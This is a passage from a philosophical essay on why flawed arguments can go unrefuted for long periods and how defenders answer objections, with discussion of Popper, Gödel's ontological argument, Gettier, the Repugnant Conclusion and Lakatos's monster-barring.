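Popper wanted to be able to say that science makes progress even if all its theories so far are false. For example, Newton's theory seems closer to the truth than Kepler's. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he defined theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false consequences, and their consequences are not exactly the same.

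In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller (the defender of Popper discussed earlier) independently showed that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. Suppose that Newton's theory has a true consequence, *t*, that Kepler's lacks. Newton's theory is false, so it has a false consequence, *f*. Then "*t* and *f*" is a false consequence of Newton's theory but not of Kepler's, because any theory that implies "*t* and *f*" also implies *t*. The definition therefore does not rank Newton's theory as closer to the truth than Kepler's.

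Newton's theory might instead do better than Kepler's by avoiding one of Kepler's false consequences, *g*. But the statement "either *f* is false or *g* is true" is true, because *f* is false, and it follows from Kepler's theory, because *g* does. Newton's theory entails *f*, so if it also entailed this statement, it would entail *g*, which it doesn't. So Newton's theory lacks one of Kepler's true consequences and again fails to do better.

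Popper accepted the refutation. Philosophers have since proposed many other definitions, but hardly anyone defends his original one. It went unrefuted for eleven years, although it appeared in a famous book and the proof against it uses only elementary logic. Presumably few people had tried to derive anything from it.

Errors can last just as long in mathematics, where people agree much more about what counts as an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood noticed that Kempe had made two colour changes at once that were each safe alone but could clash when combined. Kempe admitted the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the claim in 1976 with the help of a computer, so anyone Kempe's proof had convinced was right by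 luck.

### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel left a manuscript, dated 1970, that argues for the existence of God in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. It relies on an undefined notion of a "positive" property. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Gödel's axioms include the following:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
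- Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

He derived from his axioms that a God-like being necessarily exists.

Gödel's ontological argument became popular among logicians and philosophers in the early 1970s. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed the contradiction among its axioms until 2013, when an automated theorem prover called Leo-II found it. The program's users then took a long time to understand and check the result.

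The contradiction comes from the manuscript's definition of an "essence". It says that a property is an essence of a thing if it entails every property the thing has, but Gödel left out the requirement that the thing have the essence itself. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, so it counts as an essence of everything. Gödel also held that a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing can exist necessarily, and necessary existence is an impossible property too. But Gödel assumed that necessary existence is positive and that any property entailed by a positive property is also positive. Since necessary existence entails every property, every property is positive, which contradicts his axiom that a property and its negation cannot both be positive.

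In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) proves the inconsistency again in a different proof-checking system and confirms that it arises even in K, a very weak modal logic. Premises that contradict each other can't all be true, so the argument is unsound whatever "positive" means.

Defenders of the argument can accept this and use a version by the logician Dana Scott instead. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) explains that a small change Scott made while transcribing the argument keeps the axioms consistent. But consistent axioms may still be false. Benzmüller derives from Scott's axioms both that a God-like being necessarily exists and that everything true is necessarily true. The second conclusion would mean that nothing could have happened differently, which many philosophers consider a good reason to reject the axioms.

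Scott's change may also help explain why the mistake lasted for about forty years, since people who worked from his version had no contradiction to find. But Gödel missed it too, even though he had apparently been working on the argument since the 1940s, or possibly the 1930s (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025, *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*).

Leo-II found the flaw in Gödel's axioms by searching mechanically for proofs, not through any philosophical insight that these readers lacked. AI systems have since refuted long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Any trained logician could have found Gödel's flaw in the 1970s, or the flaw in Popper's definition in 1963, but hardly anyone in the 1780s was equipped to find the flaw in Kant's argument. It is therefore hard to infer much from how long an argument has stood without knowing who examined it and what they were able to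 notice.

### The problem of unconceived objections

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a more general lesson from cases like these. It is modelled on an argument by Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, that past scientists regularly failed to think of alternative theories that fitted their evidence equally well, so present scientists probably fail too. Mizrahi (2014), in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, puts serious objections in the place of alternative theories:

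1. Past philosophers typically failed to conceive of serious objections to their favourite theories, which were defensible at the time.
2. So present philosophers probably fail to conceive of serious objections to their own favourite theories.
3. So we should probably not believe our present philosophical theories.

The final conclusion also needs the premise that theories with serious objections are unlikely to be true, which Mizrahi supplies in a footnote. The later *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (Mizrahi 2016) restricts the conclusion to the claim that we should not believe our theories insofar as they are defensible partly because nobody has thought of the serious objections to them.

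The historical premise rests on examples. Bertrand Russell thought that proper names are disguised descriptions, and decades later Saul Kripke raised objections that many philosophers find serious. A. J. Ayer defended the principle that a statement is meaningful only if experience could bear on its truth, and in 1949 Alonzo Church published a serious objection to Ayer's formulation. Other examples include Popper's definition of closeness to truth and the standard definition of knowledge, which Edmund Gettier attacked. The later paper adds six more, including Plato's theory of Forms and behaviourism in psychology.

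Mizrahi concludes that defending a claim against objections is not the same as supporting it. In 1986 William Alston argued, mainly by answering at least seven objections, that perceiving God can help to justify beliefs about God. But he did not anticipate, for example, the objection that similar experiences have led other people to believe that there is no God, or that whatever supernatural powers exist are malevolent. Mizrahi thinks that answering seven objections is no evidence for the claim, because there is probably another that has not been answered.

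An analogy is meant to show why. An urn contains one red ball, which represents the theory's being true, and 100 blue balls, which represent objections. Each time someone draws a blue ball, they replace it with another blue one, so the chance of drawing the red ball stays at about 1 in 100. Similarly, answering an objection would not make a theory more likely to be true, because another objection always takes its place.

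### What the examples leave out

These lists include only theories that met serious objections, so they can't be used to estimate how often theories meet them. The two lists contain 14 examples. If those came from 20 leading theories, 70 percent of such theories met serious objections, but if they came from 1,400, only 1 percent did. The word "typically" in the first premise requires something like 70 percent, and the lists don't show that the figure is that high. The histories of infinity, Kant, von Neumann, Popper and Gödel likewise show that competent people can miss a flaw for a long time, but not how often they do.

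The lists also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the recorded waiting times are biased toward short ones. Popper's definition lasted eleven years and Gödel's axioms about forty, but a flaw that takes 500 years to find would not yet have been found in anything written since the Renaissance.

Even a complete record would not settle the question. If philosophers in 1900 accepted 100 theories and 60 of these had been found faulty by 2000, anywhere from none to all of the remaining 40 might have a serious flaw. Knowing when the 60 were found faulty would help. If nearly all of them had been found faulty by 1920, critics had probably found most of the flaws they were able to find. If theories were still being found faulty at a steady rate in the 1990s, more would probably follow. Neither pattern would reveal much about flaws that all the critics were bound to miss.

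It is also unclear what counts as a failure. One of Mizrahi's examples is the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is, which W. V. Quine attacked in the 1950s. In the survey Hanna used for the figures on atheism, about 65 percent of philosophers still accepted or leaned towards the distinction. Quine's objection is serious, but most philosophers don't think it succeeded. An induction from cases of serious objection is therefore much weaker than one from cases of refutation.

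### What is wrong with the urn

The conclusion of the induction is that there is *probably* a serious objection that nobody has thought of, but Mizrahi's urn analogy depends on his stronger claim that there is *always* another one. If nobody replaced the blue balls, the chance of drawing the red one would rise from 1 in 101 to 1 in 51 after 50 draws, and to 1 in 11 after 90, so answering objections would support the theory.

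The analogy also assumes that we know what is in the urn, but with a real theory that is what we are trying to find out. Suppose white balls stand for objections that fail, and black balls for objections that would refute the theory. One urn contains only white balls, and another contains 80 white and 20 black. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, then draws ten balls, putting each one back. If all ten are white, the chance that the urn is all white rises from 50 to about 90 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of ten critics. The draws are informative even though the urn never gets closer to running out of objections.

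Mizrahi anticipates the suggestion that answering an objection gives a theory some support, and replies that this merely asserts what the paper denies. But the example of the two urns supports the suggestion, because a run of failed objections is more likely if the theory has no fatal flaw than if it has one.

However, the two-urn analogy assumes that the draws are random. An author who replies to seven objections has usually chosen them, and may have chosen ones that looked answerable, which is like searching the urn for white balls. The draws also don't help if the black balls are where nobody can reach them, as with Kant's assumption about Euclid. So Mizrahi is right to be suspicious of papers that consist mainly of replies to objections. But the claim that defence is *never* support is too strong, because it would rule out support even when able and hostile critics chose the objections.

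### The exchange with Sterpetti

The 2016 paper instead uses the induction against Stanford. If Stanford's argument about science is good, so is the parallel argument about philosophy, and we should not believe our present philosophical theories. But Stanford's conclusion, that we should not believe our present scientific theories, is itself a philosophical theory. So people who accept Stanford's argument should not believe its conclusion.

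Fabio Sterpetti defended Stanford and objected that the induction over philosophy is "blatantly self-defeating", because anyone who maintains it is advocating a philosophical theory. Mizrahi answers in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science* that Sterpetti has misread the argument. Assuming an opponent's premises to derive an absurdity does not commit someone to what follows from them, and Mizrahi does not endorse the induction. Mizrahi considers such historical inductions weak anyway, because their proponents typically pick the examples instead of sampling them at random.

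Sterpetti also tried to restate Stanford's argument so that it didn't depend on samples. In this version, we have reason to think that a theory has unconceived alternatives unless we can prove that it has none, and nobody can prove that. Mizrahi replies that a bare possibility is not enough. It is logically possible that the universe's expansion is speeding up because God is blowing on the galaxies, but no evidence supports this, so it isn't a serious rival to the theory of dark energy. Likewise, a philosophical argument might always face an objection that nobody has thought of, but this alone is no reason to expect one that would succeed.

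The charge of self-defeat is less serious if the induction is only supposed to lower our confidence in philosophical theories. It would then lower our confidence in itself as well, which is awkward but not contradictory. Mizrahi's reply to Sterpetti is a more serious problem for the 2014 paper. That paper itself endorsed the conclusion that defending a theory against objections does not support it, because the induction gives us strong reasons to expect another objection. If hand-picked examples make the induction too weak to endorse, it is also too weak to support that conclusion.

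## Why do objections so rarely refute a philosophical position?

Philosophers often keep a position after meeting an objection they can't fully answer. Some are just being stubborn, but keeping the position is usually logically consistent, because most objections show only that several claims can't all be true, not which one is false.

### Choosing what to give up

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis wrote to Peter Unger, who had argued that there are no ordinary objects, such as the swizzlestick in a cocktail. Roughly, arguments like Unger's show that these three claims are inconsistent:

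- There is a swizzlestick in the glass.
- Taking one atom away from a swizzlestick always leaves a swizzlestick.
- When all the atoms are gone, there is no swizzlestick.

Unger gave up the claim that there are swizzlesticks. In a letter quoted in Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's *David Lewis's Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy*, Lewis replied that it is more certain that there are swizzlesticks than that the argument has no false steps. He could therefore reject the claim that a single atom never makes the difference, without knowing which atom does.

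When a position P entails a claim Q that looks absurd, people who are surer of P will infer Q, and people who are surer that Q is false will infer that P is false. Philosophers say that one person's modus ponens (inferring Q from P) is another's modus tollens (inferring that P is false because Q is). In *Counterexamples and Commonsense* (2020), Meg Wallace cites William Lycan's remark that a deductive proof can only be "an invitation to compare plausibility".

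An inconsistency does refute any argument that uses all the claims as premises, but it doesn't refute any particular claim.

Scientists have a similar problem, known as the Duhem-Quine thesis after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

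Philosophers can seldom check the claims in a bundle separately, the way astronomers could look for the missing planets. So they often have to decide which claim seems least plausible.

### Lewis on price

Lewis wrote in 1983 that "philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively", then added that Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier may have refuted one conclusively. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out can prove every truth of arithmetic. Apart from such cases, Lewis thought, a theory survives its refutation, but its defenders must accept something unwelcome to keep it.

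The "price" of a position here means a loss of credibility. In *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, Nolan traces this use of the word to "Holes", a 1970 dialogue that Lewis wrote with Stephanie Lewis. One character believes everything is material, and so has to say that the holes in a cheese are the cheese around them. A theory can make up for such oddities by being clear, economical or systematic.

Lewis believed that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. On this view, there are countless other universes as real as ours, some with talking donkeys. He counted the clash with common sense as a serious disadvantage, but thought the theory explained possibility and necessity well enough to outweigh it. He also thought he had to show that no theory with less serious disadvantages would explain as much. As Janssen-Lauret and MacBride point out, nearly all his readers weighed the disadvantages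 differently.

Lewis would not give up some common-sense claims, such as that we know a lot, to save a philosophical position. He treated them as more certain than any philosophical argument against them, apparently because of philosophy's poor record, which includes "discoveries" that motion is impossible and that time is unreal. Nolan thinks it is enough to give common sense a lot of weight, since hardly any interesting claim is so secure that we may dismiss every argument against it.

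### The repugnant conclusion

An example from ethics shows how an objection to one theory can become a problem for every theory. Suppose one population has ten billion people with excellent lives, at level 100 on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living. Another has a trillion people with lives barely worth living, at level 3. The second population has three times as much total wellbeing, so a theory that ranks populations only by total wellbeing ranks it higher. Derek Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and many philosophers consider it a strong reason to reject the total theory.

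But Parfit also found an argument that leads towards the same conclusion without mentioning totals. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out four claims that can't all be true. In simplified form:

1. Adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse.
2. If two populations are the same size, one with both higher average wellbeing and more equality is better.
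3. If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. A population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives is better than a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living.

Population A is the ten billion people at level 100. Adding 990 billion people at level 1 gives A+, which is no worse than A by claim 1. Population Z is the trillion people at level 3. A+ also has a trillion people, but their levels are very unequal and average only 1.99, so Z is better than A+ by claim 2. Claim 4 implies that A is better than Z. By claim 3, A is then better than A+, which contradicts claim 1.

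People who think average wellbeing is what matters reject claim 1, because adding the extra people brings the average down from 100 to 1.99. But adding one person in agony would hardly change the average, so on their view it would be better to add that person than 990 billion people whose lives are worth living.

Parfit later suggested that losing the best things in life could be a change for the worse even if it brought great benefits, which would be a reason to reject claim 2. But 99 percent of the people in A+, the ones who have least, would be better off in Z. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes another attempt by Parfit to make rejecting a premise more plausible, based on the idea that such comparisons are imprecise.

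Larry Temkin has argued against claim 3. If he is right, and if adding happy people makes a population better, then A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Someone choosing among the three would have no best option.

Michael Huemer instead gives up claim 4. His *In Defence of Repugnance* treats the Repugnant Conclusion as a theorem Parfit proved, and the intuition against it as one of the best candidates for revision. One reason to distrust the intuition is that nobody can really imagine a trillion lives.

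The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight kinds of response and says that it has been surprisingly hard to avoid the conclusion without accepting others that are just as counterintuitive. The Repugnant Conclusion still counts against the total theory, which implies it, but it counts much less if every rival theory has similarly counterintuitive implications.

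### Did Gettier refute the definition of knowledge?

In the mid-twentieth century many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier's three-page *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it seems obvious that he doesn't know it.

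Gettier's argument also relies on two explicit assumptions. One is that people can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if they are justified in believing something, they are also justified in believing whatever they deduce from it. A defender of the definition could reject either. But rejecting the first would mean accepting that we have far fewer justified beliefs, and so far less knowledge, than we think. If they rejected the second, they would have to accept that someone could start from a justified belief, reason perfectly and end up with an unjustified one.

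The remaining option is to say that Smith does know. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, thinks this might be right, though perhaps not likely. Epistemologists have abandoned dozens of accounts of knowledge because each clashed with intuition about one case. Moral philosophers are more patient with utilitarianism, even though it recommends punishing an innocent person in rare cases.

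Weatherson also gives examples of intuitions that were wrong. Many people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and for thousands of years slavery seemed acceptable to many. People also used to call whales fish. They were mistaken about fish, not using a different word, because living in water is not the most important thing fish have in common. On the theory of meaning that Weatherson takes from Lewis, a word refers to whatever property best combines fitting how people use the word with being simple and theoretically important. Justified true belief fits our use of "know" imperfectly, but it is much simpler than most of its rivals.

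The paper ends with an argument from Peter Klein that may undermine this defence. In some justified true beliefs, the justification is connected to the truth, but Smith's belief is true by coincidence. If these are two unrelated ways of having a justified true belief, then the definition covers two different things and is less simple than it looks. We would then have little reason to overrule the intuition about Smith. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight.

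How widely people share the intuition also matters. Weatherson cites a 2001 study that reported it is not universal. But Warp, Weft, and Way's *Culturally Variant Intuitions* reports that Edouard Machery later presented research suggesting that cultures differ much less than earlier studies had found.

So Gettier probably did refute the definition, though the counterexamples needed some support from Klein's argument. McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, still considers the definition a good theory of knowledge, but concedes Gettier's point that its conditions are not logically sufficient.

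### Do counterexamples beg the question?

A philosopher who thinks that Smith knows could complain that Gettier assumes the opposite. Daniel Korman faces the same complaint about his own arguments. Philosophers called eliminativists believe that there are no tables, and Korman objects that there are. Others believe that any two things make up a third, so that a tree and a frog make up a "trog", and Korman objects that there are no trogs. He admits that these arguments beg the question against his opponents, but says that Gettier's argument now also begs the question against anyone who still accepts the definition. Gettier's argument can still give everyone else a good reason to reject the definition.

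Wallace thinks that pointing to a table to refute eliminativism is not comparable to using Gettier's case of Smith to refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, defenders of that definition had no view about cases like Smith's, so the cases were new evidence. But anyone who understands eliminativism already realises that it rules out tables, so pointing to one gives an eliminativist no new evidence.

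This explains why Korman is unlikely to convert an eliminativist, but it doesn't show that his argument is unsound, since whether tables exist doesn't depend on who denies it. If denying a counterexample were enough to defeat it, anyone could protect a theory by denying all its counterexamples.

Novelty does matter, though, when we use people's reactions as evidence. If defenders of a theory feel that a case they had never considered counts against it, their reaction is informative because it goes against their interests. Once they have decided to accept the theory's odd implication, their lack of discomfort with the case is much weaker evidence.

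### Are there any knockdown arguments?

Lewis told a colleague that in philosophy it is "too easy to force a draw". Van Inwagen likewise denies that philosophy has knockdown arguments for substantive theses. Ballantyne defines a knockdown argument as one where anyone who understands it, and has no reason to doubt their understanding, would be strongly irrational to reject its conclusion.

One reason to think that there are no conclusive arguments in philosophy is that a person can always reject some premise. Ballantyne replies that this is just as true in geology, where van Inwagen believes researchers have conclusively shown that the continents move. If they have, there is motion, which the ancient philosopher Zeno denied. Likewise, if historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, the world didn't begin five minutes ago. Perhaps philosophers demand more proof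 than geologists do, but these two philosophical arguments would still be as good as the ones in science.

Ballantyne's argument is convincing, but hardly any philosophers today deny that things move. Knockdown arguments seem rare partly because people look for them in disputes that are still going on, and a position refuted by one soon loses its defenders. Popper's first definition of closeness to truth is an example, because the proof against it relied on almost nothing else that he could reject.

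Philosophers disagree even about logic, as some accept systems in which certain contradictions are true. Lewis thought this irrational, but according to a University of Manchester (2018) page about his letters, he expected neither side to persuade the other.

### Biting the bullet

The main complaint about biting the bullet is that someone willing to accept any consequence can defend any consistent position forever. If other people count accepting a consequence as answering the objection, false positions will survive as often as true ones.

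A rule against accepting strange consequences would have kept people from many truths. Atomic theory implies that a table is mostly empty space, and nobody thinks this refutes the theory. But physicists have a great deal of independent evidence for atoms, while a philosopher who accepts an absurd consequence often has only the theory that led to it. Someone who accepts the consequence only because the theory requires it gives nobody else a reason to do so. Huemer's case is stronger, because each of the premises is attractive and the alternatives are unpleasant too.

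The consequences that a position's defenders have had to accept can be evidence about whether it is true, even when nobody has refuted it. Imagine 1,000 positions, of which 300 are true. Suppose that critics can force a terrible consequence on 10 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones, and that the defenders always accept the consequence rather than give up the position. All 1,000 positions survive, so survival leaves the chance that any one is true at 30 percent. But of the 450 whose defenders had to accept a terrible consequence, only 30 are true, or about 7 percent. Of the other 550, 270 are true, or 49 percent. These figures are invented, but accepted consequences will be informative whenever critics can force them on false positions more often than on true ones.

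Philosophers have no agreed way to measure how much an odd consequence counts against a theory. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride complain that Lewis left the weighing to each philosopher's conscience, and Nolan suspects that working out the right weights may be as hard as answering the philosophical questions themselves. Some comparisons are still easy because they don't require weights. If two theories explain the same things and one has all the other's odd consequences plus several more, the one with fewer is better.

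A position's known drawbacks may also change few minds until a better option appears. According to Matti Eklund's *Trends and Progress in Philosophy*, philosophers who distrusted the notions of possibility and necessity already knew in the 1940s how hard it was to do without them. Most did not change their minds until Lewis and Robert Stalnaker offered a fruitful way to use those notions. The fact that a position still has defenders may therefore show only that nobody has yet found an alternative with fewer drawbacks.

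A new theory may seem to have few implausible consequences only because nobody has worked out what it implies. Defenders can also make a theory's consequences look more plausible than they are by redefining a term so that a counterexample no longer applies.

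## How can redefining a concept protect a claim from counterexamples?

In 1750 the mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and straight edges. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. After checking many cases, Euler had no doubt that the formula held for every polyhedron.

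Imre Lakatos (1963) used the history of this claim to study how people respond to counterexamples. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* is a dialogue in which pupils in an imaginary classroom take the sides that real mathematicians took, with the actual history in the footnotes.

The teacher starts with a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only one face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
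2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total still doesn't change.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

But some solids don't fit the formula. A cube with a cubic hollow inside has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample in 1812–13, after noticing crystals with other crystals inside them. He also described a solid like a picture frame. If four pieces of wood meet in diagonal joints at the corners, and the joints count as edges, the frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

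### Five responses

One pupil wants to give up the claim. Strictly speaking, this is correct, since the claim was about *all* polyhedra. But the formula works for a great many solids, and giving up the claim leaves that unexplained.

A pupil called Delta replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. He says that a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so it is two polyhedra. A classmate then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives a total of 3, and Delta adds to his definition that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that every point in space lie on at least one flat cut that meets the polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails this test because every cut through a point in its hole meets it in two polygons.

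Lakatos calls redefining a concept to exclude a counterexample "monster-barring", and a determined defender can always do it. A pupil in his dialogue sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Ludwig Schläfli came close to this in 1852, when he refused to count a star-shaped solid as a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula.

Exception-barring means admitting the counterexamples and restricting the claim, for instance to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) explains that monster-barrers instead deny that the counterexamples are real ones. Exception-barring is more candid, but the list of exceptions may be incomplete. Lhuilier's list left out the joined pyramids, which nobody noticed for another twenty years. A more cautious defender could claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which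 have no dents or holes. But this excludes many solids that fit the formula, such as a cube whose top slopes inwards to a point (9 − 16 + 9 = 2).

In monster-adjustment, the defender redescribes the counterexample so that it fits the claim. If a small cube stands on the middle of a larger cube's top face, the resulting solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2. One of those faces is the ring around the base of the small cube. The defender says four hidden edges cross this ring, joining the corners of the small cube to those of the large one. The ring then counts as four faces, and 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. In 1863 a mathematician named Matthiessen claimed that hidden edges and faces could explain away every exception.

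The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which uses the counterexample to find the faulty step, or lemma, in the proof. The picture frame shows that step 1 doesn't always work, because nobody can stretch a frame flat after cutting out one face. The teacher therefore restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can be flattened this way, which he calls "simple". The small cube on the large one is simple, but step 2 fails for it, because one diagonal across its ring-shaped face doesn't cut that face in two. So the teacher adds the condition that every diagonal must cut its face in two.

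Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes another of Lakatos's examples. Cauchy claimed to have proved that if a sequence of continuous functions (roughly, functions without jumps) converges to a limit, then the limit is continuous too. This is false, because the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on are continuous from 0 to 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at *x* = 1, where it jumps to 1. Niels Abel, who had found a different counterexample, restricted the claim to a safe class of functions. Philipp Seidel instead examined the proof and found that it needed an extra condition, now called uniform convergence, which roughly means that the functions approach their limit at a similar rate everywhere.

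### Did the critics change the concept?

In a later part of the dialogue, Lakatos has a pupil called Pi argue that the critics changed the meaning of "polyhedron", although Delta seems to be the one who keeps changing it. The first people to discuss the formula were thinking of ordinary solids, and for those it was true. In 1794, Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as a solid with flat faces, without realising how much this included. The critics took the definition literally and refuted a claim that nobody had meant to make. On this view, Delta's ever longer definitions only spelled out the original concept.

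Lakatos calls the critics' move concept-stretching. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) notes that people can exploit a vague concept to attack or defend a conjecture.

By stretching a concept far enough, a critic can refute anything. One pupil in Lakatos's dialogue argues that two and two sometimes make five, because two two-pound articles packed in a one-pound box make a five-pound parcel. Hardly anyone would accept this as a refutation of arithmetic. But Lakatos didn't want to ban concept-stretching, because the people who stretched "polyhedron" led mathematicians to a better theorem. Currie objects that Lakatos doesn't separate useful stretching from the "merely vexatious" kind, and doubts that any general criterion could. He can suggest only that useful stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly satisfactory.

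### Repairing a definition of knowledge

*Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares monster-barring to what the philosopher Antony Flew called the "no true Scotsman" move. In a familiar version, someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears about one who does, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would.

Philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief have the same options when they meet Gettier's example of Smith, whose belief about the ten coins is true only by luck. They can bar the monster by saying that Smith's belief wasn't really justified, or adjust it by saying that he does know. They can also say that knowledge is justified true belief except in cases like Smith's. This last claim is hard to refute only because it doesn't specify which other cases are like his.

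Lemma-incorporation is harder to apply to a definition, which usually has no proof to inspect, so the closest substitute is to examine the reasoning behind the definition. One reason to require justification for knowledge was to exclude lucky guesses. Smith's belief is justified but still true by luck, apparently because he inferred it from the false belief that Jones would get the job. This suggests adding the condition that knowledge must not be inferred from anything false.

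Unlike the exception for "cases like Smith's", this condition has consequences that a critic can check. Suppose that a club's treasurer adds up its money, gets £412, and infers that the club can pay a £50 bill. She has made a small mistake, and the club actually has £410. Her conclusion rests on a false total, but she still seems to know that the club can pay. So the new definition is probably wrong too, but its failure suggests that a false step rules out knowledge only when the person would have had no good reason for the conclusion without it.

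### Which repairs are improvements?

A good repair usually has some justification besides avoiding the counterexample. A solid cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so it gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 rather than 2. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue points out that a rule requiring at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder. Nobody would have any other reason to propose that rule, and it would also exclude the cube. The teacher's condition about stretching comes from the proof, so someone who didn't know about the picture-frame counterexample could have found the condition by asking what the proof requires.

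A good repair also has consequences for other cases. Cauchy's proof works for a globe with a map of countries on it, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped, though nobody had thought of a globe as a polyhedron. So the repair that excluded the frame also extended the theorem to curved surfaces. Later mathematicians found a more general formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2*n*, where *n* is roughly the number of tunnels. The frame has one tunnel, so the formula gives 0, which matches its actual total.

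The proof or explanation should improve too. People who understand the repaired theorem can see why the frame doesn't fit the original formula, which they couldn't learn from a list of exceptions.

The defender's motives matter less. Delta defines polyhedra as surfaces to exclude the hollow cube, but mathematicians later adopted much the same definition because their best proofs were about surfaces.

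It can also take a long time to tell whether a repair is good. Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun implied that nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. His supporters said the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, which must have sounded like an excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nearly three centuries passed before astronomers detected the shift, in 1838. Until then, a fair critic could say only that the explanation had a consequence nobody could yet check.

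### Doubts about Lakatos

Pi's account of the original concept isn't quite accurate, because Johannes Kepler was already writing about star-shaped polyhedra in 1619. Lakatos concedes in a footnote that Pi's statement is "historically false", but says this shouldn't worry us. Some readers took remarks like this to mean that philosophers may invent their own history. Currie doesn't think Lakatos meant that, but thinks he relied too much on history and should have said more about why his rules are good. Lakatos also claimed that mathematicians did not use the full method until the 1840s, and Currie asks how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it.

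Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations may not explain much of mathematics. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) accepts that Euler's formula picked out a class of solids worth distinguishing, roughly those that could be inflated into a ball. It mainly objects to Lakatos crediting such changes in concepts to his method. Mathematicians may also revise a concept because they have become interested in different problems. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* reports that Lakatos said in his doctoral thesis that his account did not cover all of mathematics, but it argues that his ideas are relevant even to highly formalised work.

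A bigger problem for philosophers is that lemma-incorporation works best when people agree about which step has failed. Anyone can see that a picture frame won't stretch flat, but people disagree about whether the free-will story defeats the premise that a perfect being would allow no evil.

An atheist could still turn the disputed premise into a condition and conclude only that there is no all-powerful, morally perfect being *who lacks a good reason to allow evil*. This argument is sound if evil exists. But most people who believe in God would accept its conclusion, since they think God has a good reason. The restricted claim no longer applies to the God whose existence was in dispute, whereas Euler's claim still applied to most of the solids he cared about after it was restricted to simple polyhedra.

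### What has survived?

A sentence may survive criticism even though the claim it originally expressed did not. Anyone who says that a position has withstood decades of criticism should therefore check what its defenders originally claimed and which version each critic examined.

In the earlier example, ten critics who each had a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw found none, which raised confidence in the argument from 30 to 80 percent. Suppose the defender rewrote one premise after the eighth critic, and any remaining flaw would be in the new premise. Only the last two critics could have found it, so confidence should rise to just 40 percent.

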